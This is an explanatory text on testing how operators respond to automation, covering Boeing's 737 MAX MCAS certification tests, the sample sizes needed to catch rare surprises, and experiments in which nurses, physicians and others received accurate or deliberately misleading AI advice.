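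The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses, and it sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers, starting with Boeing, to revisit every safety assessment that relied on pilots responding immediately and correctly, considering all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators, develop sound methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its certification rules. The last two recommendations were to set standards for displays that show a crew which action is most urgent and to require their installation.

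In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. After the crashes, an international panel of aviation authorities looked for research supporting the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognise and react to a failure, and found none.

### A slow response that changed nothing

A simulator session cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions years before the 737 MAX was certified. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the evidence. The staff are severe critics of Boeing, but on this point they rely on the company's own documents.

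In an email of 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer described recent sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens a turn. One test pilot reacted in about four seconds with the help of good teamwork, roughly in line with FAA guidance. Another took more than ten seconds to reach for the cutout switch and judged the condition "catastrophic", the worst of the four grades. The engineer asked whether Boeing should adopt that grade, assuming that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

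Boeing assumed that trained pilots would respond at once, but in the session a professional test pilot who knew the aircraft did not. That cast doubt on the assumption, even though two pilots can't show how many airline pilots would be slow to respond and the manoeuvre was unlike an ordinary climb. The session used an early version of MCAS that could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. A redesign in March 2016 raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at lower speeds, which was a reason to run the test again with more people.

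Boeing recorded the slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, in nearly the same words each time. The company found no record of giving any of them to the FAA. The programme's chief engineer told the committee's staff that he first heard of the result in 2020, while preparing for their interview.

Other warnings were also set aside. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, a test pilot noticed in flight that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs. One engineer then asked what would happen if a sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another colleague wrote that he did not consider the repeated trimming a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting it could end up badly out of trim. A review meeting a few days later decided that MCAS did not need to be redesigned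 for false sensor readings, since other systems would react to the failure and MCAS was "small in comparison". The simulator evaluation had left out the alerts from those other systems.

Boeing's tests therefore failed in two ways that need different remedies. The hazard evaluation did not recreate the situation pilots would meet in service, so its results could not have revealed the effect of the alerts, however carefully they were read. The 2012 session did produce a dangerous response, and a more realistic simulator would have added little to the warning. The team lacked a rule, agreed before the session, about which result would force a change. For example, it could have decided that if any pilot took longer than the assumed time, the worse grade would apply until further tests justified a better one. Such a rule takes no simulator time, but it can delay a project, and it works only if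 somebody outside the project sees the result. The NTSB's recommendations deal almost entirely with the unrealistic evaluation.

### The tests before the aircraft returned to service

The 737 MAX was grounded from March 2019 to November 2020. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to hold the nose up. The FAA (2020) also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew performs a procedure. This is probably the most important change, because it makes the aircraft's safety depend less on whether tests with pilots caught every problem.

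Boeing then tested the new design with four crews, three American and one foreign, from airlines that flew the 737 MAX. Each crew had a captain and a first officer. Boeing chose seven faults that would be hard to detect or manage, and the FAA accepted the choice. This time, the testers introduced some of the faults at the sensor. In one scenario, the angle-of-attack vane broke off during takeoff, and in another it read 40 degrees wrong. The crews flew realistic scenarios without being told to perform particular actions. FAA specialists helped plan and run the sessions, and European and Canadian specialists observed.

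Each of the four crews faced at least four of the seven faults. That makes at least 16 runs, or a little over two per fault on average, which is enough to expose a common problem but not a rare one. The crews must also have been prepared, because after two crashes and worldwide news coverage, any pilot entering a 737 MAX simulator would have been watching the trim wheel. The sessions were good evidence that crews could cope with the workload, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to an unexpected failure.

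FAA test pilots separately rated the severity of failures in an engineering simulator. Three certification test pilots and three operations evaluation pilots also tested an idea from foreign authorities, which was to let the crew pull a circuit breaker if a false stall warning was shaking the column. The crews eventually stopped the shaking in all 42 test cases, but not while keeping their belts and harnesses properly fastened and their attention on the flight. One pilot had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker also stopped the shaking but created new hazards that went undetected. The FAA rejected the idea, which had looked harmless on paper, after a few hours of testing with pilots showed that it would introduce a new surprise.

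In September 2020, regulators and airline crews from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union met at London Gatwick for a final evaluation of the new 737 MAX training and procedures. They judged whether these suited pilots from different backgrounds, and concluded that every 737 MAX pilot needed special training on the ground and in a simulator.

### Participants expect trouble

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, and often know in advance which ones they will get. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams suspected that this hides a weakness. They tested 18 airline pilots in an experiment published in 2013 as *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* and covered in the news article *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). Each pilot faced three emergencies from the standard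 training programme: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. They met each one both in the familiar training form and in a less predictable form, as it might occur on a real flight.

The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way to emergencies in their familiar form. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The same pilots flew both versions, so a difference in ability cannot explain the result. They knew what to do once they had identified the problem, but their training had given them little practice in identifying it. Boeing's assumption about MCAS depended on pilots being able to identify the problem.

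Accidents provide similar evidence. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* describes Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009 after the crew responded to an unexpected stall by pulling the stick back. Every airline pilot learns that this makes a stall worse. The article puts the recent rate of fatal accidents at 0.14 per million flights. A pilot at work therefore has every reason to expect an uneventful day, whereas a participant in a test that contains four failures soon learns to expect the next one.

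The obvious remedy is to leave events unannounced and hide the purpose of the session, as Mohrmann and colleagues did with their fuel leak. Casner's experiment is good evidence that this reveals problems that don't appear when events are announced. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, which summarises research on startle and surprise, also recommends varied, unexpected simulator events in training as preparation for real ones.

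Relying on each crew's first fault leaves testers with fewer useful observations. Suppose that 20 crews each face the same five faults. The testers get 100 observations, but only 20 come from crews that have not yet seen anything go wrong that day, or four per fault if the first faults are divided evenly. Testers can base their estimates of recognition time on these first events and use the later ones for questions about workload or procedure, where surprise matters less. They also need to explain the concealment to the crews afterwards.

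### Test pilots are not typical operators

Test pilots spend their careers flying aircraft that behave unexpectedly, and they often know the engineers and the design. In the MCAS sessions, the most important difference between them and airline pilots was probably knowledge of the system. In the 2012 email, the engineer asked whether pilots with training on MCAS, or at least knowledge of it, would respond fast enough. The airline pilots who later flew the aircraft had neither, so a favourable result from informed participants would have been little evidence of how airline pilots would respond.

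Using test pilots biases results toward good performance, so poor results are easier to interpret. Airline pilots may still struggle where test pilots cope well, but if a test pilot is slow, there is little reason to hope that airline crews will all be faster. The ten-second response therefore deserved more weight.

Recruiting ordinary operators costs more than using company staff. Airlines have to release them from duty, and someone has to train them on a system that has not been deployed yet, using the manual that real users will get. If they get a better briefing than future operators will, they become unrepresentative in the same way as the test pilots.

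Specialists remain useful for other purposes. The FAA's evaluators, who ranged in height from 5 feet 6 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, were well suited to checking whether a belted pilot can reach a circuit breaker, which has little to do with expectations. Test pilots can also explore dangerous conditions systematically and describe precisely what the aircraft does. A reasonable plan is to have specialists find the failures worth testing, then see which ordinary operators recognise them.

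### One fault can set off many alarms

Test plans usually introduce faults one at a time because this makes each response easy to interpret. There are also too many combinations to test them all. Fifty possible faults make 1,225 pairs and far more sets of three. Engineers therefore leave out combinations they consider extremely improbable. For this reason, Boeing never evaluated in the simulator the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor followed by a false reading from the other.

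The accidents involved one false sensor reading rather than an unlikely coincidence of this kind. Several systems reacted to the reading, each according to its own rules, and to the crew this looked like several failures at once. The NTSB saw a parallel with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Blocked airspeed probes had set off a succession of messages, and French investigators found that these did not help the crew identify the cause or the right procedure. An FAA team had already reported in 1996 that, on some aircraft, so many secondary warnings accompany a major failure that crews struggle to identify the original fault.

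Testers can deal with this without testing all 1,225 pairs. They introduce each fault where it would really begin, such as at the sensor, and the simulation reproduces the effects that follow, through to the cockpit. This still takes only one test per fault. When the FAA and Boeing examined the stabiliser system in this broader way, they found another, extremely unlikely failure in which safety depended on the pilots responding in time. Boeing added a monitor that detects the false commands and stops them.

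This remedy requires a simulator that models the connections between systems, and engineers who understand those connections well enough to check the model. In a large project, different teams often keep this knowledge in separate documents. For the return to service, Boeing had to produce a single safety analysis covering MCAS and the systems connected to it, because reviewers had previously had to trace the connections across several documents. Even with such a simulator, tests reproduce only the connections that somebody has put into the model.

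### Sessions are too short for complacency

Operators check automation less often after it has worked on hundreds of flights, a tendency usually called complacency. This may be reasonable from their point of view, because attention is limited and nearly every check confirms that all is well. A simulator session is short and full of events, and in the 737-300 experiment the testers sped up the quiet stretches. That was sensible for a study of what pilots know, but it removed the periods in which their attention would have drifted.

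Testers can include a long uneventful stretch before the first failure, but this takes a lot of simulator time. If 20 pilots each fly for three quiet hours before a single event, the testers need more than 60 hours for 20 observations, about three times the flying time of the whole 737-300 experiment. Even three hours cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over a year. Testers could check whether the quiet stretch has had any effect by occasionally asking pilots what they are thinking about, as Casner and Schooler did. The case for long quiet stretches is weaker than the case for unannounced events, because it rests on a plausible account of how complacency develops rather than a direct comparison of short and long tests of the same system.

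Testers who cannot run such sessions can still allow for complacency by treating a response time measured in a busy session with alert participants as the fast end of what to expect in service. A design that is safe only if every operator matches that time has very little margin.

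## How many operators and runs does it take to see a rare surprise?

Sarter and Woods found widespread gaps in knowledge in a study of 20 pilots, and Boeing tested its redesigned 737 MAX with four crews. Whether these samples are large enough depends on how often the surprise occurs and what the testers want to conclude. Elementary probability provides much of the answer, and it can also be used to check two common conventions, one for medical devices and one for cars.

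### The chance of seeing a surprise at least once

Suppose that every run of a test has the same chance p of showing a particular surprise, and that no run affects another. A single run misses the surprise with probability 1 − p, so n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Testers who want this chance to be 95% need (1 − p)^n to equal 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

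n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Chance of the surprise in one run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 20 runs show it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 88% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 598 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

Twenty runs will almost certainly expose a misunderstanding that half of all operators share, but will probably miss one that affects one run in a hundred. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, testers ran each fault about twice. With two runs, there is a 75% chance of seeing at least one crew mishandle a fault that half of all crews would mishandle. If only one crew in ten would mishandle it, the chance is 19%.

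### Separating the trigger from the response

The chance p combines two different things, and it helps to write it as

p = t × s,

where t is the chance that a run contains the trigger, and s is the chance that the triggered behaviour visibly surprises the operator. In the invented climb, the trigger is a climb rate that the aircraft cannot sustain. Suppose that pilots select such a rate on one flight in a hundred, and that the resulting change of mode visibly surprises half of them. Then t = 0.01, s = 0.5 and p = 0.005.

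If the testers let pilots fly ordinary flights and wait for the trigger to occur by chance, they need 598 runs, or about 15 working weeks in the simulator at an hour per run. With the same pilots and aircraft, a scenario that forces an unsustainable climb every time raises t to 1 and p to 0.5, so five runs are enough.

Testers can force a trigger only if they know about it, from operators' reports or from the system's written rules. A learned component has no such rules, although automated search can find some of its triggers. Repeating the known scenarios with more operators improves the estimate of s for those scenarios but does not reveal triggers that nobody has thought of.

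Testers can reduce the number of runs even if they know only roughly which conditions trigger the surprise. Suppose the engineers suspect that heavy aircraft at hot, high airports are a problem, but don't know exactly which climbs will fail. If these flights make up 5% of all flights but contain 80% of the triggers, then t for these flights is 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.05 = 0.16. Testers who simulate only these flights need 36 runs instead of 598. These runs will miss the 20% of triggers that occur on other flights, so a few runs should cover other conditions.

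The value of s depends on the test as well as the system. If half of the operators are surprised but the testers' measures detect only half of those surprises, s falls to 0.25, and the number of runs needed rises from five to 11. The value also falls when operators expect trouble. In the earlier example of 20 crews and five faults, only four crews met each fault unprepared. Four runs have a 94% chance of showing a surprise if s = 0.5, but only 34% if s = 0.1.

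Carmakers make a similar distinction when they rate hazards under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the standard's three ratings as severity, exposure and controllability. Controllability is the driver's ability to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Exposure is much like t, and a lack of controllability is related to s, though many surprised drivers will still keep the car under control.

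A test with forced triggers measures only s, so if half of the pilots are surprised, this doesn't mean that half of all flights will contain a surprise. To estimate that share, the testers also need t, which has to come from flight records or other evidence about how the system will be used.

### What it means when no surprise occurs

A test without a single surprise does not show that p is zero. It does make high values of p implausible, and the same formula gives the limit. If n runs show nothing, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. This gives the rule of three:

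upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

If a surprise doesn't appear in 100 runs, it could still occur in up to about 3% of runs. Testers would need about three million runs without the surprise to support a claim that it occurs in fewer than one in a million.

Forcing the trigger in every run tightens the bound. Twenty clean runs with the trigger forced put s below about 15%. If flight records show that t is 0.01, the rate in service is below about 0.15%. Without forcing the trigger, testers would need 2,000 clean runs to reach that bound. The calculation depends on an accurate value of t and covers only this trigger.

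All of this assumes independent runs, and runs by the same person are not independent. A pilot who understands a mode will probably understand it on all ten flights, so the tenth adds less than a first flight by somebody new. Statisticians describe the similarity with a within-person correlation ρ, which runs from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical results. If each person makes m runs, the usual correction divides the total number of runs by

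1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 operators, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 200 runs are then equivalent to about 71 independent ones, and the upper bound after a test with no surprises rises from 1.5% to about 4.2%. More runs by the same 20 operators would help less and less, and could never bring the total above the equivalent of 100 independent runs. Forty operators doing five runs each would also make 200 runs, but these would be equivalent to about 111 independent ones.

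The correction is approximate because it is meant for the precision of averages, not a count of zero. A more detailed model, in which each operator's chance of surprise follows a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 2.8% for the same numbers. The value of 0.2 is also an assumption, and it can't be checked from a test with no surprises. A cautious tester can count operators instead of runs, which gives a bound of 15% for 20 operators.

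### Twenty successes from twenty drivers

ACEA, the European carmakers' association, published the *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009) as a voluntary guide for advanced driver assistance systems. Experts in the RESPONSE 3 research project delivered the first version in 2006. Under the code, developers can use an expert panel, a test with ordinary drivers, or a direct recommendation from the development team to show that drivers will be able to control a system.

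By convention, all 20 of 20 participants in the driver test must meet the criterion, and testers take this as evidence that at least 85% of all drivers would meet it. In the code itself, 20 valid data sets per scenario count only as a basic indication, a judgment based on practical experience.

Researchers at BMW derived the numbers in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021). If exactly 85% of drivers could control the situation, the chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed is 0.85^20, or 3.9%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so a perfect result counts as evidence that more than 85% of drivers could control it. The rule of three gives about the same limit, since it puts the highest plausible failure rate after 20 successes at 3/20, or 15%. Nineteen drivers would already be enough, with a chance of 4.6%. The researchers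 think the standard required 20 because it assumed a two-sided test, but a test with 2.5% on each side would need 23, so perhaps the standard used 20 because it is a round number.

The convention therefore agrees with the formulas, but 85% is a low standard for a dangerous situation. Even after a perfect score, about one driver in seven could still fail. The result also applies only to the tested scenario and to drivers like those in the sample. The rule also rejects many fairly good systems. If 95% of drivers can control a situation, all 20 drivers in a test will succeed only 36% of the time.

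If one participant fails, the testers need 30 participants to support 85%, and if two fail, they need 40. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* recommends 59, which allows for four failures, since people sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the system, such as misunderstanding a question. The testers must choose the number in advance. If they start with 20 drivers and add ten more whenever exactly one fails, a system at exactly 85% gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 3.9% to 6.6%.

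The paper also applies its reasoning to earlier experiments by Naujoks and colleagues, in which 21 or 22 drivers had to take over from an automated car. The BMW researchers suggest that drivers should have their hands on the wheel within seven seconds. Every driver did so when a sound accompanied the request. With only a visual request, a substantial share did not, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. A sample of this size can quickly reveal a poor warning, but it is too small to establish that a good one works for nearly everybody.

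Higher standards require large samples. Even if no driver fails, it takes 29 drivers to support a 90% standard, 59 to support 95% and 299 to support 99%. The BMW researchers consider validation studies with more than 100 participants impossible and recommend expert assessment instead. Experts may well find faults that 20 drivers would miss, but their opinion cannot replace measurements of how drivers respond, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots showed. "Impossible" also seems too strong. More than 750 people tested 70 vehicles in seven European countries during the L3Pilot project, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), the project's successor to the older code. These people were spread over many vehicles, so they do not form one sample of 750, but a large industry project can evidently recruit hundreds of participants.

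When a test has several criteria, the BMW researchers would judge each one separately. With 45 participants and five criteria, a system could then pass even if two people failed each criterion. If they were all different people, ten of the 45 would have failed something. Whether that is acceptable depends on which criteria they failed, and the testers should decide this before the test too.

### Fifteen users per group

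The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives guidance on testing them with users in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users and warns that some devices may need more. People often quote this less strictly as "about 15". Nurses and patients who use the same pump are separate groups, so that test needs at least 30 people. The manufacturer's own employees should not take part except in rare cases.

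The formula gives 15 people a 95% chance of revealing a problem that affects at least 18% of users. The chance falls to 79% for a problem that affects 10% of users, and to 14% for one that affects 1%. These are chances per critical task, because every participant performs all of them and the trigger is therefore usually present.

The number comes from a long dispute about usability testing. In 1993, Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer modelled the discovery of usability problems with the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n. Across the projects they examined, a single user revealed 31% of the problems on average. At that rate, five users should find about 84%, and many designers concluded that five were enough.

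Laura Faulkner put this to the test in 2003 with 60 people of varying experience, who all used the same software. She drew 100 samples of each size from their results and counted how many of the known problems each sample contained. The FDA reproduces her figures:

| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
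| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

The average for five people closely matches Nielsen and Landauer's model. But a company runs its test once, and with five people it might be unlucky and miss nearly half of the problems. Faulkner's objection is about this variation between samples, and it is convincing for a safety test. Designers who test five people, fix the problems they find and then test five more are in a better position, because later rounds can catch what the first one missed.

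Even Faulkner's figures are too optimistic for rare surprises. Her percentages cover only the problems that turned up among her 60 participants, and a problem that affects one user in a hundred had a 45% chance of appearing among them. She also counted every problem equally, whether it was annoying or dangerous.

An average discovery rate can also mislead when some problems affect far more users than others. Suppose half of the problems each affect 60% of users, and the other half each affect 2%. The average is still 31%, but five users will find only 54% of the problems, because they find nearly all the common ones and few of the rare ones. The FDA makes a similar objection to published formulas, which assume that the probability of finding a problem is known and the same for every user, and that finding one problem does not affect the chance of finding another. It concludes that no formula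 can give the correct sample size for a particular device, and presents 15 users as a practical minimum.

### Finding a problem and estimating its rate

In Boeing's 2012 session, one of the two test pilots was slow. This was a valuable discovery, but it tells us almost nothing about how common slow pilots are, because the 95% confidence interval for their share runs from about 1% to 99%. In the 737-300 experiment, 16 of 20 pilots left out the autothrottle, and the interval is still wide, from 56% to 94%. Testers need about 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing a problem that occurs in 5% of runs at least once, and about 450 to estimate its rate to within two percentage points.

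The FDA wants validation tests mainly to discover use errors and find which part of the device contributed to them and why. It does not want manufacturers to accept or reject a design by an error rate. For example, it does not accept the target that 90% of first-time users with minimal training program an infusion pump in under five minutes, according to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Manufacturers had claimed to beat such targets without explaining the remaining risk from the failures they observed. A test with fifteen participants could not have supported a claim of 90% anyway, because even if all fifteen succeeded, the lower bound on the success rate would be only 82%.

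The guidance illustrates the alternative with an invented test of an infusion device. Three participants start to purge the tubing before disconnecting it from the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, tests it again and sees no errors on this task. If the second test has 15 participants, a screen that still causes one user in ten to make the error would pass about one time in five. The absence of errors alone is therefore weak evidence that the redesign worked. The interviews add considerable support because they identified the cause, and participants in the second test no longer reported confusion.

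The two purposes also call for different uses of the same simulator time. With 60 operators and one forced event each, testers could try 12 different triggers on five operators each, with a 97% chance of seeing any particular surprise that affects half of the operators. Or they could give all 60 the same trigger and, if no surprises occurred, conclude that its surprise rate is below about 5%. The first plan is usually the better start for a new system whose triggers are mostly unknown. The second makes sense once the testers know which surprise would be most dangerous.

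## How do operators perform when the AI is right and when it is wrong?

An operator who accepts a wrong output may feel no surprise at the time. For example, a nurse might agree with a dashboard that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and be surprised only later, when an alarm goes off. A test that counted only surprises might end before then and record nothing unusual. To detect over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, testers have to compare operators' decisions with the ground truth. They need cases where the AI is wrong and cases where it is right, and they need to know how operators would have done without it.

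### Joint Activity Testing

The Cognitive Systems Engineering Lab at Ohio State University has worked on Joint Activity Testing since 2020. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, describes the method's aim as evaluating people and machine together as the challenge they face increases.

Testers first choose cases whose true outcome they know and order them by difficulty. When an AI gives advice, a case can be difficult because a person would find it hard or because the AI's output is far from the truth. For example, a patient with obvious symptoms becomes a difficult case if the AI rates the risk as low. Operators then work through the cases with and without the AI, and the testers score joint performance on each one.

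The testers plot these scores against the level of challenge, alongside the scores of people working unaided. The AI helps where the curve for people using it is above the unaided curve, but operators would have done better alone where it is below. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for companies that may want to license the method, calls a collapse in performance under difficult conditions "brittleness" and lists both speed and accuracy among the measures the graphs can show.

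The unaided curve matters because some cases are hard with or without AI. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed five experiments in which people gave an answer, saw AI advice and answered again. In one, 258 people planned trips. When the advice was misleading, their final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Their accuracy before the advice had varied almost as much, so final accuracy alone would exaggerate how much the harm from bad advice differed between versions. On average, misleading advice lowered accuracy only from 47.3% to 45.7%.

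### Ten patients and four displays

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods applied the method to nursing and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

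The participants always saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The study had four conditions:

- no help from the AI
- a percentage giving the AI's prediction that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations by the AI that marked relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The university's account gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and over 100% worse.

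A loss of more than 100% sounds impossible, but the percentages do not count correct decisions. AI Frontiers describes them as the change in concern relative to how well participants distinguished emergency from non-emergency patients without AI. As a formula, this is roughly

effect = (change in concern, in the right direction) / (unaided concern for emergencies − unaided concern for non-emergencies).

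Suppose that unaided participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for the others, a gap of 4 points. If an accurate prediction raises concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 9.2, the effect is 2.2/4, or +55%. If a misleading prediction lowers it from 7 to 2.6, the effect is −4.4/4, or −110%. At −100%, participants are as concerned about an emergency patient as they would be about a typical non-emergency patient without AI, and below −100% they are less concerned.

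The size of the gap affects how serious a given percentage is. If unaided participants could barely tell the patients apart, with a gap of only 1 point, a loss of 110% would be a shift of 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. The percentages also describe ratings, so they do not show how many patients would have received the wrong care. But AI Frontiers reports that when misleading predictions accompanied routine cases that people handled easily on their own, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

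### Why the annotations had so little effect

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations could have directed participants to data that contradicted a wrong prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker.

Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the display. Its content may have mattered as much as its colour. Operators can turn a percentage into a concern rating almost directly, but they still have to interpret a marked heart rate. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the prediction was both the most noticeable item on the screen and the easiest to use. Testers could separate them by showing the same percentage in small grey type.

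The researchers' further analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and that the AI changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the results to laziness. If they are right, telling nurses to be more careful would help little, because the nurses did not know which cases needed extra caution.

### How an average hides a collapse

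AI Frontiers describes an imaginary patient whose heart rate has been rising slowly for hours. The AI misses the trend and marks the patient as low risk. Suppose this patient is one of ten in a test, the AI is accurate on the other nine, and the effects are the same as in the example above.

| Case | Concern without AI | Concern with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, accurate prediction | 7 | 9.2 | +55% |
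| Non-emergency, accurate prediction | 3 | 0.8 | +55% |
| Patient with the rising heart rate, misleading prediction | 7 | 2.6 | −110% |
| Average over all ten patients | | | +38.5% |

A hospital that saw only the average effect would conclude that the AI helps its nurses considerably. It would miss that, with the AI, they worry less about this patient than unaided nurses worry about patients who are fine. The average effect would still be +5.5% if the AI misled nurses about three patients in ten, and would reach zero only if one prediction in three were misleading.

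The average also gives minor and serious errors equal weight. An unnecessary visit to a stable patient takes a few minutes, but a missed emergency can be fatal. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists the researchers' two proposed minimum requirements for AI in safety-critical work: evaluate people and AI together, and do so across a range of AI performance from strong to weak. The example shows why testers should also report results for strong and weak AI performance separately.

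### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In an early experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

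More recent experiments with professionals have found smaller effects. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care physicians each treat six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a simulated ward. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommended doses and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses.

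The researchers, not an AI, wrote all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, which would probably have prevented the treatment. About six of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead without the physician stopping them or asking for a senior opinion.

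Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch than they might be in a hospital. The doses were extreme, and the physicians had as much time as they wanted. They also knew that nobody had yet evaluated the AI on current patients. Asking them whether they would stop a recommendation may have suggested that some recommendations needed stopping.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the physicians, showed that they looked at the AI's screen more often after unsafe recommendations than after safe ones. But they did not look more at the explanations on that screen or recheck the chart and the monitor to find out why the advice was odd. This agrees with the nursing study, in which the annotations did little to counter wrong predictions.

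Küper and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatology professionals with an average of 15.5 years of experience. They made 24 judgements, five of them with misleading AI advice. According to Liu, accuracy on those five fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it. In a similar experiment on art with 244 non-experts, it fell from 51.2% to 34.0%. Both the tasks and the people differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that expertise caused the professionals' smaller drop.

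The dermatology professionals kept a correct first answer 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 67% in the art experiment. But when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art experiment. Their caution protected them from bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from most of the good advice. Individuals in the art experiment showed a similar trade-off, as people who did better on the five misleading cases tended to do worse on the other 19 (a correlation of −0.42). A test that scored only the misleading cases would therefore favour a display that people ignore.

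The physicians and the dermatology professionals all gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This may be one reason they resisted bad advice better than the nursing students did, because their own answer gave them something to compare the advice with, as the attentive passengers had in the Eindhoven driving study. But few systems in service ask for the operator's answer first, so a test that does may underestimate over-reliance.

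### When the quality of the advice changes

A reliable AI can become less reliable, for example when a hospital begins to treat a different group of patients. Liu's reanalysis includes a chess experiment that imitates such a change. In one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth of 30 trials. Players chose good moves 70% of the time in the ten trials before the drop, 21% in the next five and 33% in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice got no worse, so fatigue or harder positions don't explain the decline.

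The recovery shows that people can learn to distrust a source that keeps failing. Ten trials were too few to show how far the recovery would have gone, and an operator who sees the outcome of a decision only days later would have less to learn from. The chess result also means the order of cases can affect joint performance, so a wrong prediction after nine accurate ones may do more harm than the same prediction at the start of a session.

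Training people to assess their own performance may not help them when advice is misleading. In an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 people, a tutorial helped participants who had misjudged their own performance to judge it more accurately. When the advice was misleading, the tutorial changed their accuracy by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0), so a moderate benefit remains possible.

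### Predicting cases that nobody tested

Morey and Rayo write that they designed Joint Activity Testing to help testers anticipate how people and machine will respond to scenarios outside the test. According to the licensing page, these predictions include brittleness in rare but critical scenarios.

As an invented example, suppose that the effect of an AI prediction is +55% when it is 10 percentage points from the correct value, zero when it is 40 points off, and −55% when it is 70 points off. These results lie on a straight line. If the line continues beyond the tested range, a prediction that is 100 points off will have an effect of −110%.

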